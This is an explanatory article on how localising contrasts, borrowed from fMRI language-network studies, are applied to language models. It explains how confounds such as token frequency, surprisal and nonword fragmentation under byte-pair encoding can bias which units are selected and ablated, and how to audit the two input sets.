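# Matching language-model control inputs on length, token frequency and surprisal

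## What a localising contrast measures

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Models trained on this one task can also translate, do sums and follow a story, and researchers want to know which parts of the network support each capability. One common method, which comes from brain imaging, is the localising contrast. The researcher gives the model target inputs, which call on the capability, and control inputs, which don't call on it but should otherwise resemble the targets. The researcher then looks for components that are more active on the targets.

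The method depends on how closely the control inputs resemble the targets. If the controls are also longer than the targets, or contain rarer letter strings, a component that responds to length or rarity will show a difference too, and the comparison alone cannot distinguish it from a component that supports the capability.

### Tokens, units and confounds

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, while an unusual string breaks into several, and the number of tokens per word measures this fragmentation. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, which are called blocks in the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each block revises the list at every position using the tokens before it. A unit is one entry in that list at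 one layer, and its activation is the value it takes on a given input.

A nonword is a pronounceable letter string that is not a word of the language, such as "blay". Frequency is how often a word or token occurs in a large body of text. Psychologists often give it as a Zipf value, a logarithmic scale on which 3 is about one occurrence per million words and each additional point is a tenfold increase. Surprisal measures how unexpected a token is in its context. A token to which the model assigns probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit and a probability of 1/1,024 gives 10. A confound is any property that differs between target and control inputs and also affects activations. Length, frequency and surprisal can all be confounds.

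### The localiser for the human language network

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small volumes of brain tissue, called voxels, as a proxy for neural activity. The areas that respond to language lie in slightly different places in different people, so averaging many brains location by location blurs these areas. Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010), in *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, set out to find them in each person separately, with a scan of 15 to 20 minutes.

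That required a contrast strong enough to detect in a single brain. Earlier clinical work had compared tasks such as reading a short text with looking at a cross on a screen, which gives a strong signal but plausibly also picks up regions that do nonlinguistic work. Fedorenko and colleagues used a narrower contrast, between sentences such as THE DOG CHASED THE CAT ALL DAY LONG and lists of nonwords such as BOKER DESH HE THE DRILES LER CICE FRISTY'S. Someone reading the list still has to recognise letters and work out how the strings sound. In the terms that Shain, Kean and colleagues (2024) use in *Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network*, the list mostly lacks the meaning of individual words, the grammar that joins them, and the meaning of the phrases they form.

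Fedorenko and colleagues made the nonwords from the sentences themselves. They removed the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs) and left the function words and grammatical endings in place. They cut the content words into syllables, changed one sound in any syllable that was an English word, and recombined the syllables into nonwords with as many syllables as the words they replaced. Then they shuffled the items across sentences, which broke up the grammar. The final words and nonwords did not differ significantly in number of letters (P = 0.11) or in the frequency of letter pairs (P = 0.29). Participants saw the items one at a time, in capitals, and for most participants each word or nonword stayed on the screen for 350 milliseconds.

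Controlling for spelling could not remove one confound. Sentences are more interesting than gibberish, and a bored reader's brain may be less active. The second experiment therefore added a memory task, in which participants judged whether a given item had appeared in the string they had just read. Nonwords are harder to remember (participants got 85.5% right, against 98.4% for sentences), so any effect of effort should now have produced more activation for the nonword lists. The activation maps looked much the same as before. A third experiment repeated the contrast on new participants, both in reading and in listening. Thirteen regions passed validation, each present in at least 80% of participants, though three of them met one of the four criteria only marginally.

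Later work has strengthened the case that nonwords are a fair control for people. According to *The cerebellum specializes for language*, the contrast gives the same result across tasks, materials, languages and modes of presentation. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* reports that it finds the same regions as a comparison of natural speech with acoustically degraded speech, which involves no nonwords. Fedorenko and colleagues did note that their nonword lists probably engage some language processing, because the lists still contain words like "the", and a fragment such as "the malvite" can pass for a noun phrase. This weakens the contrast but does not make it identify the wrong regions.

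### From brains to language models

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this localiser to language models, using the same stimuli that neuroscientists use. Their procedure has four steps.

1. They give the model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 nonwords. (A person in a scanner typically sees 96 strings.)
2. For each input they record the activation of every unit at the output of every Transformer block, at the final token, where the model has processed the whole input.
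3. For each unit they compare its 240 activations on sentences with its 240 activations on nonword lists, using a Welch t-test.
4. They rank all units in the network by t-value and keep the top of the ranking, for example the highest 1%.

A model with 32 blocks and 4,096 units per block has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 candidate units. The top 1% is 1,310 units. The smallest set that AlKhamissi and colleagues disabled was the top 0.125%, or 163 units.

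Step 3 deserves a closer look, since it decides what counts as a language unit. The Welch statistic divides the difference between two means by the uncertainty in that difference:

t = (S − N) / √(s²/240 + r²/240)

Here S and N are the unit's mean activations on sentences and on nonword lists, and s² and r² are the variances around those means. If the two variances are equal, the formula reduces to t ≈ 11 × d, where d is the difference between the means in standard deviations. A unit whose means differ by half a standard deviation therefore has a t of about 5.5, which chance alone would be unlikely to produce even once among 131,072 units. At this sample size, if many units respond to a property that differs consistently between the two sets, many will far exceed the usual significance thresholds.

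Because step 4 takes a fixed percentage, it always selects the top 1% of units, or 1,310, whichever two sets of text are compared. The human version also takes a fixed share. *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network* describes the usual rule, which selects the 10% of voxels with the highest t-values inside each of six search areas. Those areas come from the scans of 220 other people, and the model version has no equivalent. In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) applied the localiser to a small model of their own, using 160 sentences and 160 nonword lists, with a significance threshold in place of a percentage. A threshold can select no units, but it doesn't protect against a confound, because a difference in frequency or length can produce significant t-values just as a difference in meaning can.

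### What happens when the located units are disabled

A high t-value shows that a unit's activation correlates with the difference between sentences and nonword lists. To find out whether the model needs these units, AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated (disabled) them in ten models and used three benchmarks to measure what the models could no longer do. SyntaxGym and BLiMP test grammar (BLiMP uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is acceptable), while GLUE tests broader language understanding. For comparison, they disabled the same number of units chosen at random from the rest of the network, repeating this with three different draws per model. Some of those random units may also have been selective for language, which if anything works against their hypothesis.

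Removing the top 0.125% of units lowered benchmark performance by 0.8 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a large effect by convention, while removing the same number of random units lowered it by 0.1. The table shows the average percentage score over the three benchmarks for four of the ten models of AlKhamissi and colleagues.

| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% removed | Random 0.125% removed | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed |
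|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 69.5 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 72.4 | 51.6 | 72.5 | 40.4 | 70.9 |
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 70.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 55.9 | 76.1 |

Removing just 46 units from Gemma-2B lowers its score by 24 points. The size of the effect varies considerably, though. Removing 163 units (the 0.125% level) from LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct lowers the score by about 21 points in one and under 2 in the other. At 1%, every model is seriously impaired. Given the prompt "The quick brown fox", Falcon-7B produces a jumble of unrelated words without its top 1% of units, but still finishes the phrase correctly without a random 1%.

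These strong results establish that the ranking finds units on which the models depend heavily, but it is less clear what those units do. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out a difference from the brain: people with damage confined to the language areas can often still calculate and reason, whereas a model without its located units can no longer take in an input sentence, and so fails at any task posed in words. One would expect this failure if the units process language, but equally if some of them do something more basic that reading any text requires.

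### Why random units leave the question open

Fedorenko and colleagues matched their stimuli for human readers. They equated the number of items and syllables, and checked letters and letter pairs, because people process these on the way to meaning. Tokenisers don't divide text into syllables. "Dog" and "chased" are common enough to get one token each in most vocabularies, while "detlerence", from one of the nonword lists, is split into several. Twelve words and twelve nonwords therefore differ in length for a model, even though a human reader sees them on the screen for the same time. AlKhamissi and colleagues cut their inputs to at most 12 tokens, which keeps the lengths similar but doesn't make the content of the tokens any more alike.

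Balancing the sentences and nonword lists on letter pairs does not balance them on token frequency either. A nonword can be made of ordinary letter pairs and still break into tokens that are rare in the model's training data, or that rarely occur there in that order. Surprisal also differs, probably by a lot, because each word of a sentence narrows down the next, while a shuffled list of nonwords provides very little information about what comes next. Since the network is trained only to predict the next token, predictability very likely affects how its units respond.

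Suppose a unit is simply more active on frequent tokens than on rare fragments. Comparing its activity on 240 sentences and 240 nonword lists gives a large positive t-value, so it joins the located set. Later layers use the information it carries, so disabling it hurts performance on grammar tests. Most random units have small t-values, and disabling them has little effect. AlKhamissi and colleagues observed this outcome, but it would look the same whether the located set consisted of units for language, units for token frequency or a mixture. Because random units differ from located ones in every respect at once, the comparison shows only that the selection was better than no selection.

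AlKhamissi and colleagues found that small sets of localised units predict activity in the human language network better than random units do. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) notes that this network is sensitive to n-gram surprisal, the unexpectedness of a word given the few words before it, so the localised units could predict its activity only because they track predictability.

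Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, used a stricter comparison to test localisers for arithmetic and for reasoning about false beliefs. In 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, they disabled the most active 1% of units, the least active 1%, and random sets. Disabling the most active units did not do significantly more damage than disabling either of the other groups. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, disabling the least active units did more damage than disabling the most active ones. The result does not refute the language localiser, which they did not test and whose effects are much larger and more consistent. But it does show that a model can depend heavily on units that do not rank high on the contrast, so damage after ablation is poor evidence of what a contrast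 has found.

The choice of control may change the conclusion as well as the list of units. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) replaced nonwords with minimal pairs, two versions of a problem that differ in one relevant detail, such as "the key is" and "the keys are". The two prompts in a pair are nearly equal in length and in the rarity of their tokens. Han and colleagues also ranked neurons (units inside the blocks) by an estimate of their causal effect on the answer, which multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between the two versions by the sensitivity of the answer to that neuron. Disabling the top 0.1% for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% and on reasoning tasks by less than 0.5%. AlKhamissi and colleagues could not find this separation between language and other abilities.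 The difference in results cannot be attributed to the control alone, because Han and colleagues also studied much larger models, disabled a smaller share of a different kind of unit, and selected units by estimated causal effect, whereas the older method selects them by difference in activation. Separating these explanations would require testing both kinds of control on the same model, with the same selection rule and the same number of units removed.

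## Auditing the two input sets for unwanted differences

Sentences and nonword lists differ in token frequency, fragmentation and surprisal, but a localising contrast produces only one number per unit. To know what that number could reflect, a researcher has to measure the differences between the two sets and work out how they combine.

### How confounds add up

Assume that a unit's activation a on a given input is a simple sum:

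a = m + cK + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + e

K is 1 for a target input and 0 for a control input, so c is the effect of the capability, which the researcher wants to know. The confounds x₁ and x₂ could be the average Zipf value and average surprisal of the input's tokens. The slope b₁ is then the change in activation per Zipf point, and b₂ is the change per bit. The baseline m is the same for every input. The remainder e covers everything else that affects the unit and is assumed to average zero in both sets.

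If the confounds average T₁ and T₂ in the target set, the mean activation on targets is m + c + b₁T₁ + b₂T₂. If they average C₁ and C₂ in the control set, the mean activation on controls is m + b₁C₁ + b₂C₂. Subtracting the control mean from the target mean gives

D = c + b₁(T₁ − C₁) + b₂(T₂ − C₂)

The difference in means equals the capability effect plus, for each confound, its slope times its imbalance between the sets.

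In this example, a unit contributes nothing to the capability (c = 0) and has slopes of 0.3 per Zipf point and −0.1 per bit of surprisal. The targets are 2 Zipf points more frequent than the controls and 4 bits less surprising. Frequency contributes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and surprisal contributes −0.1 × −4 = 0.4, so D is 1.0. With a standard deviation of 1 within each set and 240 inputs a side, t is about 11. If the researcher then finds controls that are as frequent as the targets but leaves the surprisal gap at 4 bits, D falls to 0.4 and t to about 4.4. The unit still looks clearly selective, even though the researcher can truthfully report that the sets were matched on frequency.

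The imbalances are the same for every unit in the network, but the slopes differ between units. The localiser keeps only the top-ranked units, so it will favour those whose slopes happen to align with the imbalances, even if the slopes average zero over all 131,072 units of a model.

Imai, King and Stuart (2008), in *Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference*, break down the error in a difference of means in much the same way, for medical and social research. One term comes from imbalance in measured characteristics and another from imbalance in unmeasured ones. Random assignment in a drug trial makes both terms zero on average. But researchers can't randomly assign whether a given string is a sentence, so a localising contrast lacks that protection, and a confound that the audit misses stays in the result.

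### When two biases cancel

Both biases in the example were positive, so matching on one property helped, but biases can also have opposite signs. The table gives t for three units under the same imbalances as before, assuming that matching one property leaves the gap in the other unchanged. Unit A is the one from the example. The activity of units B and C rises by 0.1 per bit of surprisal, and C also has a real capability effect of 0.5.

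| Unit | No matching | Frequency matched | Surprisal matched | Both matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no capability effect | 11.0 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 0 |
| B: no capability effect | 2.2 | −4.4 | 6.6 | 0 |
| C: capability effect of 0.5 | 7.7 | 1.1 | 12.0 | 5.5 |

For unit B, the two biases nearly cancel without any matching (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2). Matching on frequency alone removes the positive bias and leaves −0.4, an error twice as large. The same step is worse in practice for unit C, which supports the capability, because it lowers C's t from 7.7 to 1.1 and so probably drops it from the located set. Matching on surprisal alone instead makes B falsely look selective.

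Steiner and Kim (2016), in *The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias*, show that if two uncorrelated confounds bias an estimate in opposite directions, removing one makes the total error larger whenever the remaining bias is at least half the size of the one removed. In the example, it is two thirds the size. They also show that adjusting for one confound can increase the imbalance in the other. That warning applies here, but their formula for the size of the increase doesn't carry over directly. It assumes that people end up in a treatment group partly because of both confounds, whereas a string's frequency and surprisal do not make it a sentence.

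With text, choosing controls to narrow the frequency gap can narrow or widen the surprisal gap, depending on how frequency and surprisal are correlated within the pool of candidate controls. Suppose that among candidate nonword lists, each extra Zipf point comes with 1 bit less surprisal. Choosing lists that are 2 points more frequent then also shrinks the surprisal gap from 4 bits to 2. If each extra point came with 1 bit more surprisal, the same choice would widen the gap to 6 bits. The researcher therefore has to remeasure every property after each change to the controls, including those the change was not meant to affect.

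### Tabulating both sets

An audit starts with a table that has a row for every property that might affect activations. Raw differences are hard to compare across rows, since 2 Zipf points and 4 bits are on different scales. Dividing each by the pooled standard deviation puts them on a common one:

standardised mean difference = (T − C) / √((s² + r²)/2)

T and C are the property's means in the target and control sets, and s and r are the corresponding standard deviations. Here is such a table, with invented values that keep the gaps from the example.

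| Property | Targets: mean (SD) | Controls: mean (SD) | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipf value | 5.0 (0.8) | 3.0 (1.2) | 1.96 |
| Surprisal, bits per token | 6.0 (2.0) | 10.0 (2.0) | −2.00 |
| Tokens per input | 14.0 (2.0) | 14.4 (4.0) | −0.13 |

The standardised difference also gives an estimate of how much an imbalance can shift a unit's t-statistic. With 240 inputs in each set, a confound adds roughly 11 × slope × standardised difference to t, where the slope is measured in standard deviations of activation per standard deviation of the confound. For a unit with a slope of 0.3, a standardised difference of 0.1 adds about 0.3 to t, and a difference of 2 adds about 6.6.

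Token counts vary twice as much among the controls, although the last row looks balanced. Whether this matters depends on the shape of the unit's response. The linear model does not account for spread, but a unit might respond only to very rare tokens, such as those with a Zipf value below 2. If Zipf values are normally distributed with a mean of 4 in both sets, about 2% of tokens fall below 2 when the standard deviation is 1, and about 16% when it is 2. The unit would therefore respond much more often to the set with the larger standard deviation.

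Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found such curved responses when they recorded neurons inside the blocks of 17 models while varying the number in the input. Every model had hundreds or thousands of neurons whose activation peaked at an intermediate number. Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with the number returned only those whose activation rose or fell steadily, so it missed the neurons with intermediate peaks.

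Some localisers apply a nonlinear function to the activations. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) takes the absolute value of each activation before comparing grammatical with ungrammatical sentences. Suppose a unit's activations are normally distributed with a mean of zero in both sets, but with a standard deviation of 1 in one set and 2 in the other. The raw means are equal, but the mean absolute values are about 0.8 and 1.6. A confound that has the same mean in both sets but varies more in one could produce this difference. For these reasons, Imai and colleagues recommend comparing the whole distributions of the two groups, ideally for all properties jointly, since two sets can match on frequency and on length separately while only one of them contains long inputs with rare tokens. Overlaid histograms for each property and scatter plots for the most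 important pairs will reveal most of these differences.

The values in the table should describe the text the model receives. AlKhamissi and colleagues cut their inputs at 12 tokens, so statistics for all 12 words or nonwords would partly describe text that never reached the model. The measurements can also be imperfect. For example, published word frequencies rarely come from the model's training data. Steiner and Kim show that adjusting for an imperfect measure of a confound removes the bias from that confound only in proportion to the measure's reliability. With a reliability of 0.75, at least a quarter of the bias remains even when the measured values balance perfectly.

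An audit can reveal differences other than length and frequency. One of two smaller localisers that AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed from neuroscience compares 100 hard arithmetic problems with 100 easy ones to find units that respond to mental effort. The hard problems use numbers between 100 and 200 (151 + 192), and the easy ones use numbers between 1 and 20 (7 + 15). The two ranges don't overlap, so no selection from these problems could balance the size of the numbers. Size is a serious rival explanation because Wu and colleagues found neurons in all 17 models they studied whose activation tracks the size of a number. On inputs not used to choose it, the best neuron in each model had a correlation with number size of between 0.68 and 0.98.

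The other localiser is meant to find units involved in reasoning about beliefs. It compares 10 stories in which someone holds a false belief with 10 in which a photograph, map or other record is out of date. In the example pair that AlKhamissi and colleagues print, the belief story is about a named family and its correct answer is "False", while the other story is about an unnamed country and its correct answer is "True". They average activations over all the tokens in the prompt, including the answer. One pair can't show whether the full sets differ in these ways, so an audit should count names, people and answers in all 20 stories.

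### Why a non-significant test does not show balance

Many researchers would run a t-test on each property of these 20 stories and call the sets matched on any property where p exceeds 0.05. *A common misapplication of statistical inference* (Sassenhagen and Alday, 2016) surveyed issues of *Brain & Language* from 2011 to 2013 and found 86 articles that reported properties of their stimuli or participants whose values were known exactly. In 58 of them (67%), the researchers ran significance tests on those properties, and in 47 of the 58 they took a non-significant result to mean that the groups were equal.

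The result of a t-test between the two sets depends heavily on the number of inputs. With 10 inputs in each set, a difference of half a standard deviation gives a t of 0.5/√(2/10), or about 1.1, well below the 2.1 needed for significance.

| Inputs per side | t for a difference of 0.5 SD | Largest difference that stays non-significant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.94 SD |
| 20 | 1.6 | 0.64 SD |
| 100 | 3.5 | 0.28 SD |
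| 240 | 5.5 | 0.18 SD |

So the belief stories could be almost a full standard deviation longer than the photograph stories and still pass. A researcher can even make the sets pass by discarding inputs. With 240 inputs in each set, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations gives a t of 3.3. Discarding three quarters of each set at random leaves the expected difference at 0.3 but lowers t to about 1.6. This is why Imai and colleagues warn against using such tests to decide whether inputs are matched well enough.

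The p-values that Fedorenko and colleagues gave for their words and nonwords have the same problem. Their P = 0.11 for the number of letters corresponds to a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations with 10 items per set, but only 0.07 with 1,000. Without the number of items, readers cannot tell whether the lengths were close.

Sassenhagen and Alday have a more basic objection, which applies however many inputs there are. A significance test uses a sample to draw conclusions about a larger population, but the audit concerns only these inputs, and the researcher has measured all of them. If the targets in the set are half a standard deviation more frequent than the controls, that difference can bias the contrast whether or not it holds for sentences in general. The test also doesn't account for the slope, which is how strongly a property affects the activations. With very large sets it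 flags differences too small to matter, and it can flag large differences in a property that hardly affects the activations. In simulations with 20 items per group, Sassenhagen and Alday found that testing stimulus properties can lead researchers to needlessly reject half or more of their manipulations as confounded.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends equivalence tests to anyone who wants to claim that a difference is negligible. The researcher fixes a margin, which is the smallest difference that would matter, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. This test suits a claim about a population, such as all the problems that a template could generate. For a fixed set of inputs there is no sampling error, so the researcher can simply compare the standardised difference with the margin. The advice to fix the margin in advance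 still applies, because a margin chosen afterwards can always be made wide enough to include the observed difference.

In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) compared 50 sentences ending in a common phrase ("a glass of cold water") with 50 versions ending in a rarer one ("a glass of cold beer"). They found no significant difference in surprisal for any of eight models and concluded that simple differences in frequency did not significantly affect surprisal. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, the estimated difference was 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5. That interval includes both zero and sizeable differences, so the result would be a poor reason to leave surprisal out of an audit.

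### Deciding which differences to remove

Removing every imbalance the audit finds is a mistake if the capability affects the unit partly through one of the imbalanced properties. Suppose that understanding a sentence changes some property x by an amount Δ, and that x changes the unit's activation with slope b. The capability's total effect is then c + bΔ, where c is the part that doesn't pass through x. Matching the sets on x removes bΔ and leaves only c, which can be worth knowing but isn't the total effect.

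A nuisance is a difference between the two sets that comes only from how they were built and isn't part of the capability as the researcher defines it. In the belief localiser, the word "True" or "False" at the end of a story is a nuisance. Balancing it across the sets doesn't change the research question.

It is less obvious whether real words are an unwanted difference. Sentences contain them and nonword lists mostly don't. A researcher could remove this large imbalance by using scrambled sentences as controls, and AlKhamissi and colleagues did present such strings ("in because new robbery soon every angry directions") to the units they had located. But knowing what words mean is part of understanding language. A researcher who contrasts sentences with scrambled sentences is looking for units that combine words, and could miss units that respond to the meaning of each word separately.

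Whether a property is a nuisance depends on the research question. The size of the numbers is a nuisance if the arithmetic localiser is meant to find units for mental effort of any kind, but representing size is presumably part of the capability if the localiser is meant to find units for arithmetic. A researcher interested in effort could use three-digit numbers in both sets and make only one set require carrying, for example 147 + 186 against 141 + 132. The numbers would then have the same number of digits and be similar in size, but the contrast would cover only the effort of carrying rather than effort in general.

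Extra inputs can sometimes separate a nuisance from the capability when matching can't. Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether the neurons they had selected responded to numbers or just to particular digit tokens, so they presented the same numbers as digits ("17") and as words ("seventeen"). For the neurons that responded most strongly to an intermediate number, the two response curves correlated at 0.59 to 0.70 in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. This suggests that the selected neurons are somewhat sensitive to the number itself, but much of the agreement also appears in random neurons, and the evidence was weaker in the Qwen models.

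Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences need a similar check, because they can share nearly all their words and still differ in surprisal. Leivada and colleagues found that the ungrammatical "a glass of water cold" raises surprisal, but that a grammatical oddity such as "a glass of cold laptops" raises it even more, in all eight models. Adding odd but grammatical sentences would therefore help to distinguish units that respond to broken grammar from units that respond to anything unexpected. It is harder to decide whether surprisal is a nuisance variable when the capability is language as a whole, because predicting words may be part of how a model understands them. When a property's status is in doubt, researchers can run the contrast with and without matching on it, and report the two resulting sets of units as answers to different questions.

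## Matching token count when nonwords split into fragments

Fragmentation is easier than surprisal to classify as a nuisance. It arises in the tokeniser, before the model has processed anything, so few researchers would count it as part of an ability to use language. Giving every input the same number of tokens still leaves most of the difference between inputs in place, because of how tokenisers build their vocabularies.

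### How byte-pair encoding divides a string

The most widely used tokenisation method is byte-pair encoding. It builds a vocabulary from a large sample of text before anyone trains the model.

1. Split every word in the sample into single characters. These are the first tokens.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and add that token to the vocabulary.
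4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the vocabulary reaches a size chosen in advance.

Suppose the sample contains only "the" (10 times), "dog" (6), "then" (4), "hen" (3) and "do" (2). The first four merges are:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 17 | he |
| 2 | t + he | 14 | the |
| 3 | d + o | 8 | do |
| 4 | do + g | 6 | dog |

To tokenise a new string, the program splits it into characters and applies the same merges in the same order. "Dog" becomes one token, but the nonword "thog" stays as four because none of the merges applies to it. Although "th" is the second most common letter pair in the sample, it never became a token because an "e" always follows it there, and the first merge had already joined the "h" to the "e". Nonwords can therefore have ordinary letter pairs, as those of Fedorenko and colleagues did, and still split into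 several tokens.

A real vocabulary works the same way with many more merges. The program merges the pieces of a frequent word until a single token covers it. A nonword rarely occurs in the sample, so the program has to assemble it from pieces made for other words, which need not mean anything. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give the example of "northeastern", which the tokeniser of Llama-2-7b splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Capitalisation also changes the count. "Hawaii" takes two tokens and "hawaii" takes four. Participants in the original brain experiments read their stimuli in capitals, so a researcher who reuses those stimuli should count tokens in the exact form that the model will receive.

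### What a 12-token limit keeps

AlKhamissi and colleagues print one sentence and one nonword list from their localiser. The slashes below mark where a tokeniser might split them, but they don't come from a real tokeniser.

- to the directors the problem appeared a matter of intr/igue or diplom/acy (14 tokens)
- ot m/omp vo det/ler/ence f/rot m/ogs el/ib/once pol/ved ro op um/mos/ite com/bl/ision (24 tokens)

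Twelve words or nonwords produce at least 12 tokens, so truncating at 12 tokens leaves every input with exactly 12. The sentence above loses only its last word, while the nonword list loses nearly half its items and stops after "el", the first piece of "elibonce".

Total tokens equal the number of items multiplied by the average tokens per item, so two sets with the same total but different fragmentation must differ in the number of items. The table gives approximate values for inputs of 12 tokens. The last column uses the fact that if items average f tokens, one token in f ends an item. A cut at an arbitrary point therefore falls at the end of an item with a probability of about 1/f, provided the items vary in length.

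| Tokens per item | Items that fit | Chance that the final token completes an item |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (plausible for simple sentences) | 10 | 83% |
| 2 | 6 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 33% |

AlKhamissi and colleagues record activations at the final token. In most sentences that token would complete a word, but in at least half of the nonword lists it would be the beginning or middle of an unfinished string. Reading at another position, or averaging over positions, changes this problem but introduces others. Many of the sentences also now break off before the end. An audit table that lists only token count would miss these problems because the counts match perfectly.

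### How models assemble words from fragments

These differences matter because models process the pieces of a word differently from a series of separate words. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that Llama-2-7B's vocabulary contains whole, split each one at random into two to five pieces ("ca" and "ts" for "cats"), and gave the model the pieces after the 100 tokens that preceded the word in the original text. At each layer, they looked up the vocabulary entry closest to the activations at the last piece. By layer 15, this entry was the intact word in more than 80% of cases, and 93.2% of words were the closest entry in at least one layer. When they introduced a typo instead, which also breaks a word into unfamiliar pieces, the share peaked at about 40%.

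In each Transformer block, attention moves information between positions, and a feedforward network then transforms the activations at each position separately. Kaplan and colleagues found that the feedforward networks of a few layers supply the representation of the whole word. For split words ending in "-ing", "-ion" or "-est", they disabled the feedforward updates that matched the whole word, which came from about 5% of layers. Recovery of the word fell from 85% to 18%, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen updates had little effect.

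They then asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. It got 88% right with nothing disabled, 74% with random updates disabled, and 41% with the updates for the country's name disabled. Damaging word assembly therefore causes failures on a geography test, and it could equally cause failures on the grammar benchmarks that AlKhamissi and colleagues used. Word assembly is thus a candidate for the basic operation, required for any reading, that a localiser might find instead of language.

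Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process by scoring how closely the activations at a split word's last piece, near the end of the network, resembled those for the intact word. (A score of 1 means they point in the same direction.) In Llama-2-7B, "po/or" scored 0.91 and "err/or" only 0.48. Both end in the same piece, so the difference must come from the first. They tested thousands of such pairs by copying activations from the successful word into the run of the failed one. Copying the attention output at layer 1 (counting from 0) closed 53% of the gap. In pairs that share the first piece instead, such as "fo/lder" and "fo/od", the attention output closed 1% of the gap and the feedforward output closed 53%. Attention therefore carries information forward from the earlier piece, and the feedforward network combines it with the last one.

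This goes beyond the general mixing of neighbouring tokens. Copying the attention output closed 50.8% of the gap for split words, but only 6.2% on the same measure for ordinary phrases with the same last word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". The two stages appeared in all twelve models studied.

### Why a contrast with nonwords may select this machinery

One experiment by Busigin and Pinter closely resembles a localiser, because it begins with the same subtraction. They took the fifth of split words that the model assembled best and the fifth that it assembled worst, and subtracted the mean activations of the second group from those of the first. They then tested the resulting pattern on words they had not used to compute it. At layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, it ranked a successfully assembled word above a failure 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% of the time in running text. A comparison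 of means can therefore pick up a strong signal of whether pieces have formed a word. Sentences and nonword lists differ in this respect, since pieces nearly always form words in a sentence but rarely do in a nonword list.

Their method needs an intact single-token version of each word as a reference, so it cannot show what happens with nonwords. Kaplan and colleagues made nonwords by taking 10,000 words of two to four tokens and shuffling the tokens among them while keeping each token's position, so that "ing" from "direct/ing" still came last. They then classified each item as a word or nonword by its four nearest neighbours in the activations of Llama-2-7B at the final token. Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers and reached 89% at layer 13. The words and nonwords consisted of the same kinds of tokens, so neither token count nor the frequency of single tokens can explain the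 result.

Kaplan and colleagues also wanted to rule out that the model merely recognises common token sequences. They repeated the test at the second-to-last token of longer items, where accuracy reached only 61%, and concluded that the signal depends on a complete word. That conclusion seems too strong, because a model that only tracked common sequences would also do better at the last token. The first two pieces of a shuffled item may well be the start of a real word, and the last piece adds one more unlikely transition. Both explanations have the same practical consequence for a truncated nonword list, because activations taken inside an item contain much less information about whether it is a word.

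Feucht and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the current token and its neighbours from the activations at one position. In the early layers of Llama-2-7b, accuracy dropped sharply at the last tokens of multi-token words from Wikipedia, but not at other tokens. Results were similar for Llama-3-8b. The researchers infer that a representation of the whole word replaces information about its pieces, and they leave open what happens with plausible but invented names. If the replacement occurs only for known words, units that encode the current token's identity will behave differently in sentences and nonword lists, even if they play no part in meaning.

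The direction of the contrast limits which units a localiser is likely to select. Units that gather information from earlier pieces probably do more work on nonwords, which have more pieces, so they would get low or negative t-values and not be selected. Units that are active once the pieces have formed a known word would get positive t-values. Selecting these units is reasonable, since recognising words is arguably part of language. But the nonword lists differ from sentences both in containing no known words and in needing far more assembly, and using the contrast to find language units means attributing the sum of the two effects to language. None of these experiments used a localiser, so how much the located units overlap with those that assemble words is still unknown.

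### Effects on the layer where a capability appears

Words split into more tokens also take more layers to assemble. Busigin and Pinter measured how early in Llama-2-7B the last token's activations held enough information to close 80% of the gap between failed and successful words. They did by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words. The step from two tokens to three accounts for about three of those four extra layers.

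At layer 3, a model may have finished assembling the words of a sentence while still assembling the nonwords. A unit in that layer could show a large difference only because the two inputs are at different stages of assembly. The affected layers depend on the model's design. Assembly took 1 to 5 layers in models such as Llama, which use rotary encoding to represent the relative distance between tokens. It took 5 to 10 layers in models such as GPT-2, which learn a separate code for each absolute position. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested both types, so this could explain some of the differences between models in where the located units lie.

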